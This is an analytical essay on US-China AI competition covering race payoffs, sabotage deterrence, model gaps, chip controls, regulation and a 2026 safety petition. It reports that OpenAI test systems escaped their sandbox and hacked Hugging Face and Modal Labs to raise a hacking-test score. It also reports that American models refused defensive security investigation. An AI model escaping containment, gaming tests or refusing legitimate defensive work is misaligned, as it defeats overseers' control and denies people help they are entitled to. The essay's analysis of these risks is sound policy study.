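Two advisers can therefore agree about China's intentions and still give opposite advice, because one puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 50. Or they can agree on that chance but differ over whether China would hold back. Their advice also depends on how much they value winning. If winning safely were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 70 percent before holding back became the best response to a rival that held back.

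The two states may also see the danger differently, and a race can start even if only one of them thinks the risk is low. If Washington put the risk at 10 percent and Beijing put it at 50, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and race as well, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a bid for dominance, and its three authors are an unusual group to do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. According to Transformer, Wang has argued for years that the United States must win an AI race with China, whatever it takes. Yet the three reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would not wait for it to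 succeed. China would have good reason to stop the project, since success would let the United States dominate it, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would suffer along with everyone else. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin by spying on its rival's AI companies, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. If that was not enough, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues see no good protection against this. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during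 construction.

The threat of sabotage could change both states' payoffs. Suppose sabotage succeeds two times in three, and success leaves the racer with 1 and the other state with 2. Racing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4. A state that restrains itself can sabotage a racing rival instead of racing too, so restraint is worth about 1.3 against a racer, compared with 1 for racing back. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does. This would explain why Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff can hold without a long treaty negotiation or much trust.

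Those numbers are based on the assumption that sabotage usually works and does not start a war. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see. But a state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to act before the project succeeds, when the work may look much like the development of the next chatbot. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and that measurements of what AI can do are often wrong. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

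Hendrycks and colleagues recommend secret sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes an attack hard to notice. For the same reason, a state could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. They want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, to build data centres far from cities and to allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from threatening projects. These measures would help, but they require a good deal of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development as toothless because states could not verify it. But a state that can see enough of a rival's project to know when to sabotage it can probably also check many of the rival's promises.

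They still want states to compete over ordinary AI, and urge governments to spread it through the economy, manufacture chips at home and build drones. So even in a strategy based on national rivalry, a country can adopt AI energetically without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start by accepting two assumptions behind the case for racing. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons:

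- **War.** If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have reason to attack before anyone finished building it.
- **Loss of control.** Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in what AI can do. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop and test ways of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. The United States might beat China and lose its democracy.

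Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The Americans might keep their project secret, but that would be very hard with huge data centres and thousands of employees. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal American work, the United States loses its lead, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

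Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. With these values, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. They say that a state needs less trust as mutual restraint becomes better compared with mutual racing. This is true only if racing alone remains worth much less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would need to be 67 percent confident that its rival would show restraint, even though mutual restraint would still be worth ten times as much as mutual racing.

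They also give an example in which a government does race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. If it considered Chinese dominance only half as bad, and thought China equally likely to lose control, racing and holding back would be almost equally bad. The case for racing can therefore depend heavily on treating defeat as equivalent to extinction. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test. The 10 percent risk in the example is more than 30,000 times as high.

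The argument works well against people who expect a sudden and total victory. People who expect gradual progress can avoid it, but they have less reason to think that being first matters. Advantages that are large but not total are a harder case for the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure without affecting its nuclear deterrent. A state might well want such a weapon first, and its rival might not risk a war to prevent it. Rivalry could therefore push both states a long way towards superintelligence even if neither wanted to take the final step.

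Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, which would make it easier to check whether countries are holding back. That distinction is doubtful when the companies that sell AI to the public are also trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues counted several such projects at large corporations in 2025. A company could reach a dangerous level of capability by making each new model a little better for its customers, without any government having decided to race.

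### What happened in Intelligence Rising

Katzke and Futerman cite a role-playing exercise, Intelligence Rising, as evidence that a state might attack if it fell behind. Most games have 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide which AI research to pursue, and they can keep some of these choices secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed the 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024:

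- No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the person running the game offered this choice almost every time.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one side broke it.

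Good endings almost always required cooperation between the states. When players paused development before the most advanced stage, they often avoided a catastrophe.

Such games can't show how likely any of this is in reality. The three people who ran them also designed the game, judged the outcomes and helped write the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Under their rules, companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and teams had set conditions for winning. Players may therefore have broken agreements because the rules rewarded it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, their choices tell us little about whether real governments face the same rewards.

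The players were also far from typical leaders. Most lived in Europe or North America, including those who played Chinese officials, and many already worked on the risks of AI or were training to do so. Their unwillingness to delay is more striking because such people might be expected to be unusually cautious. But losing control of an imaginary AI harms nobody, so the exercise is more useful for finding weak points in a plan than for predicting how real leaders would act. For example, the theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the team that thought it was winning.

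### How much of the race is talk?

Some researchers think that people who describe a race are helping to create one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called a race for decisive advantage a fiction in his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He fears that it could come true because people believe it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, however, he calls it plausible that a leader in AI could at some point keep its advantage indefinitely.

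His warning makes sense in a trust dilemma. If American officials hear often enough that China is racing, they may come to believe China probably won't hold back. Racing is then their best response, even if China had no plan to race, and once China sees them racing, racing becomes its best response too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the claim that China is racing would make little difference, since both states would race anyway.

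In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the Chinese government cared more about using AI throughout the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, believed that no race to AGI had begun, though the rhetoric had moved in that direction. Race talk isn't limited to American companies, however. Russian president Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world (CSIS, *AI and Grand Strategy*).

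*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use the race as a reason to remove safety rules. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, thinks such policies make sense only if a lead lasts, if rules seriously slow companies down, and if the extra speed makes the country safer. He disputes all three, noting on the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

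This is good evidence that ordinary leads in AI fade quickly. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since supporters of a race expect a lead to grow once AI improves itself. They can also cite the shrinking gap as proof that China is close behind. Abiri's evidence that good rules can help innovation is less direct, because much of it comes from research on environmental regulation.

Scharre objects to the term "arms race". He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which competition makes rivals' military spending grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the normal 4 to 5 percent. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total. Doubling that amount in one year would have increased the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. In a later interview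 with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and said the real competition was over adoption.

Scharre still sees danger in the competition, which he calls a security dilemma. If armed forces believe they are in a race, they may release AI systems before testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous air flow around the rotors. In April 2000 this air flow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without a foreign rival.

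Supporters of a race can fairly reply that their rivals' investments are real, whatever they are called. Scharre's figures leave out private companies, which do most of the spending on AI. The leading developers are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has called AGI the company's primary objective. A company that buys chips to run chatbots can later use those chips to train something more powerful. A cautious government will therefore consider what its rivals could build as well as what they say they want.

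But we would expect the same spending from a country that wants more productive factories and better hospitals. A government cannot tell from a rival's spending whether that rival would stop short of superintelligence if others did. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme would give China a strong reason to enter a race it had not entered.

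## How much do national paths in AI differ?

The White House said in July 2025 that the United States had to win the AI race. Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and now works at Stanford, doubts that the leading countries are running the same race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides the competition into several areas: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in another.

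Kahl thinks a clear victory for either the United States or China is less likely than an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers. American companies would keep their lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would sell slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world and put more AI into machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption.

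If Kahl is right, rivalry has pushed both countries to adopt AI without pushing them towards the same kind of AI. But the differences could be temporary. A country short of chips has to make do with smaller models, whatever its leaders prefer.

| Late 2026 | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | A few companies with most of the world's computing power | Many companies, some months behind | Few developers, further behind |
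| Spread through the economy | Mostly up to companies | National targets for 2027 and 2030 | Subsidies and shared computing centres |
| Openness | Best models closed | Most leading models free to download | Mixed |
| Regulation | State laws, voluntary federal testing | Binding rules for public services, wider law planned | One broad law, partly delayed |
| Military use | Large budget, policy on human judgement | Secret budget, close ties to companies | Up to each member state |

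### How far behind are China's best models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of what AI models can do. Every leading model on that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026 vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. But Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who estimated that the gap fell from 15 percent early in the year to about 3 percent in September.

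A gap of a few percent and a gap of eight months can both be accurate. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
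| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

A test on which both models get nearly everything right cannot show which is better. CAISI therefore also estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using this formula for the chance that the model solves the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

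The gap also changes with each new release. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In November Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months.

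A delay of this length matters little for most economic purposes. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points a year to growth, and one country gets each improvement eight months later than its rival. Its economy would be about 1.3 percent smaller than without the delay, and it would not fall further behind.

The delay could matter more in a conflict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests by British and American government testers. In the first, models were given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the second, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Nobody defended the simulated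 network, so neither result shows how well the models would do against a real opponent.

### Who uses AI, and who directs its use?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and do not aim to build AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus programme, which covers fields from science and manufacturing to public services. The council wants use of new AI-enabled devices and agents to exceed 70 percent of its potential by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear how officials will measure this.

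American companies make most of these decisions without government targets, and they have far more money to spend on data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of the country's output. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion.

It is hard to say whether the United States or China uses AI more. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with about 16 percent in China. But the official China Internet Network Information Center had counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, more than a third of China's population. Microsoft started from data on its own products, so it may have missed many people who use Chinese apps. The Chinese center relied on a survey and may have counted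 people who had tried a chatbot only a few times.

Business surveys are also hard to compare. Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure at the end of 2025 was about 18 percent, but its survey included smaller companies and covered only the previous two weeks. These figures do not show that Europe's stricter law has left its companies behind in everyday use of AI.

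China has a clearer lead in robotics. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Wang notes that some Chinese researchers expect general intelligence to come from combining AI with robots, not from better language models alone. If Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, China's emphasis on factories could bring it more power than slightly better chatbots would. But Ding's theory is about the whole economy, and robots are only one part of the economy.

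### Why do Chinese companies give their models away?

Most leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Their American rivals usually keep their best models closed and rent access to them. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

An incident in July 2026 shows why some users prefer models they can run themselves. Two OpenAI systems under test escaped from a supposedly sealed computer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with the most advanced American models, but the models refused to help because the work involved hacking. The team then downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and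 used it instead.

Chinese models are also cheap. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. In the month to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. This suggests the model is popular with developers who shop around, but OpenRouter's figures leave out the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

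Open models create a security risk because anyone can use them, including criminals and foreign governments, and a company cannot easily withdraw a model that others have downloaded. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

The difference between the countries is also less fundamental than it looks. Epoch AI's data include a Chinese model that customers could use only through the company's service, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and an American model that anyone could download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Trump's action plan also encouraged open models. Openness may depend more on a company's position in the market than on its nationality. A company with the best product can charge for access, while one that is catching up gains users and outside improvements by giving its product away. If so, a Chinese company that took a clear lead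 would have good reason to keep its best model closed.

### Is China's path a choice or a result of chip controls?

According to Kahl, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Wang also puts the American lead at about seven to one, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. China does have plenty of electricity. Wang notes that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States.

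A scarcity of chips has influenced what Chinese companies build. DW (2026) reports that they responded to the American controls by concentrating on open models with "good enough" technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that the shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese companies have shared. A company with few chips has a strong reason to make its models efficient. It also saves computing power if customers run the models on their own machines.

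But the shortage explains only part of China's emphasis on using AI in industry, which began before the controls. The government launched its Internet Plus programme, a forerunner of AI Plus, in 2015, and its 2017 national AI plan already gave manufacturing a large role. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes China's path to both government policy and the constraints on its industry.

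China's chip shortage is also partly its own choice. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress in Washington had calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the chip previously designed for China. Wang writes that Beijing restricts purchases because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. It has accepted slower progress now in the hope of depending less on the United States later.

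The remaining shortage will probably last for years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese production in 2026 to reach only 1 to 2 percent of American production. Wang once thought China was better placed in the long run, but he has changed his mind, partly because he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to become competitive.

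It is less clear whether the controls have kept China's models behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. This counts against the idea that a country can preserve a lead just by denying chips to its rival. But the gap might have narrowed faster without controls, and two or three months is at the low end of current estimates.

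Chinese companies may also have made progress by copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts say this is not the only explanation for their progress. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese companies up to nine months behind.

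Anthropic has argued for closing gaps in the controls on chips so that democracies keep their lead. It has a commercial interest in this, since its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) points out that chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so each chip that goes to one country leaves one fewer for the others. Controls can miss some uses of American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American hardware and cloud services help Chinese models spread abroad.

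China's focus on industry therefore looks more lasting than its preference for small, open models. If Chinese companies had as many chips as American ones, they would probably build larger models, but the country would still have factories to automate and an ageing workforce. The export controls may also have lasting effects, because China is unlikely to give up a separate chip industry it has spent years building, even if the United States relaxes the controls.

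### Rules at home

Trump began by removing rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, note that he cancelled Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and that his action plan called for removing barriers to innovation. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. Some of those laws remain important, such as California's requirement that the largest developers publish their safety plans.

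By the summer of 2026 his government had become more cautious. Cain reports that an export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then briefly the world's most capable model, until 1 July. In August officials showed the largest companies a voluntary plan to give the government 30 days to test new models for hacking ability before release. Ferguson (2026) had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that only money and physical limits restrained AI development, since nobody meaningfully regulated it.

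That description fits China less well. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. The rules protect the Communist Party as well as users, because they require AI content to reflect "core socialist values". Rapley (2026) adds in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that the government has pressed employers to slow job losses. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng.

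The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and places stricter duties on companies whose AI affects jobs, schooling or access to public services. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. It did so partly to help European companies compete and partly because the technical standards they needed were not ready.

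Competition has affected the timing of Europe's rules, but the EU has not given them up. American policy has moved towards rules since the summer, although the United States still believes it is in a race. Its officials acted after AI systems proved able to break into real companies, so fear of the technology can push a government towards rules even when fear of a rival discourages them.

### What can smaller countries choose?

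India cannot match the leaders' spending. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, less than the largest American technology companies now spend on computing clusters in a day. Much of the money pays for cheap access to chips for Indian researchers and start-ups. The government has also supported models for Indian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to serve well. In late 2025 it decided it did not need a separate AI law for now.

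The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but few engineers of its own. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and has published open models called Falcon. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. It needs American permission to import the chips, and its main AI company, G42, had already promised to remove Chinese equipment. In the same month Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, justified such exports by citing the need "to win the AI race", according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. America's desire to win gave the Emirates something to bargain with, but the deal also limited their choice of partners.

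The Netherlands has a different kind of influence through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted sales of some older models there. Few countries have such an asset, and the Dutch have used theirs mostly in line with American policy.

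A country can still use AI heavily without leading in its development. Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first in the world, estimating that about 64 percent of working-age people there used AI in late 2025, more than twice its estimate for the United States. But most of these users rely on foreign models, which a supplier could withdraw. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that a supplier may not give even a few weeks' notice. Open-weight models reduce this risk because a government can keep copies, but it still needs chips to run them.

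### Military AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments reveal little about their military spending on AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University estimated from Chinese purchasing records that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. These figures cannot show how much the two countries' spending differs, because they come from different years and cover different things, and the Chinese records leave out secret contracts.

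Neither the United States nor China has banned autonomous weapons. An American directive, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review some weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but few real weapons would meet its definition, which requires, for example, that they be impossible to switch off. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so each member state sets its own policy.

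CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) called the American position on military AI coherent and warned that the United States would have to defend it against challenges at home as well as abroad. The most public challenge so far has been a dispute over who decides how the armed forces may use a company's models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

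The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

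The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned either use. Officials could believe in human judgement over weapons and still object to a supplier setting the terms. But it matters whether a limit is set by policy or by contract, because a government can change its own policy at will but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. Rivalry between companies weakens contractual limits, because if one developer refuses, the government can turn to another whose models are good enough.

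There is no known public dispute like this in China. Wang writes that the heads of Chinese AI companies cannot forget how the state treated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticised its financial regulators in 2020. An American company can still take its government to court. By Kot's reasoning, though, American insistence on unrestricted use would make it harder for foreign governments to see American commercial AI as purely civilian.

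### What has converged?

All the governments compared here want more AI in their economies. Even the EU, which has the strictest AI law, plans to put €20 billion towards a few very large computing centres. Governments have also come to treat chips as a strategic resource. The United States and the Netherlands restrict their export, China is building its own, and India rations access to them through subsidies.

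China and the United States have also begun to fear the same danger. China's state security minister warned in September that foreign models could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, according to ABC News, and the American testing plan responds to the same threat. This similarity need not come from rivalry, since even governments that were not rivals would have reason to test a program that can break into banks.

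Governments still differ over which uses to forbid, how closely to direct companies and whether to rely on binding law. These differences have lasted through more than three years of intense competition since ChatGPT's release. That is a short time compared with the decades over which electricity and nuclear power spread, and AI has changed a great deal even in that time. Companies have diverged less than their governments. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of Chinese developers, but nearly all of these companies build large language models, train them on similar hardware and sell them for the same tasks, such as writing software.

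## Can rivals agree to slow AI down?

American and Chinese officials both want AI models tested before release, which can delay a release by a few weeks. In 2026 many people inside the leading AI companies went further and asked for the means to slow AI development. The responses from Washington and Beijing are the best test so far of whether rivals can choose when a technology arrives.

### The petition and the break-in behind it

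On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its systems had escaped during a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the systems also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

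A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). The signatories feared that AI systems would speed up AI research until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as meant for a slowdown that might become necessary later.

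The signatories turned to the government because they thought competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products could also break US antitrust law.

Some of their employers had already taken similar positions. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, and in September he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leading companies stand to gain from a slowdown that also binds the competitors behind them. But many signatories were researchers whose pay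 depends on the industry's growth, so self-interest explains their support less well.

A few politicians responded favourably. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the petition and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace.

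The people with the power to negotiate with China were much less receptive. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all answered that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

### What did the September summit agree?

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had already agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

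The two governments published closely matching accounts of the result. The seventh of the eight items in the Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), commits the two countries to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the American fact sheet contains the same two commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

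Neither government announced a limit on training, computing power or model releases. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If OpenAI's systems had broken into a Chinese bank in July, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an American government attack. A prompt, credible warning could have stopped them from retaliating. But the governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or how much each would reveal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said who would staff the channel. A government that had just lost control of an AI system might also hesitate to tell its main rival.

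### What happened in November?

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The plans included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

There is little public record of the dialogue's own November session. In a Caixin essay of 24 November on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as due that month. More is known about Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

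Bessent described the pledge on military AI in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One version covered any military decision, including a small drone's choice of target, while the other covered only major military operations. China's official account is vaguer. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but they do not mention a military pledge. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge would be hard to check in any case, because an attack approved by an officer looks the same from a distance as one that nobody approved.

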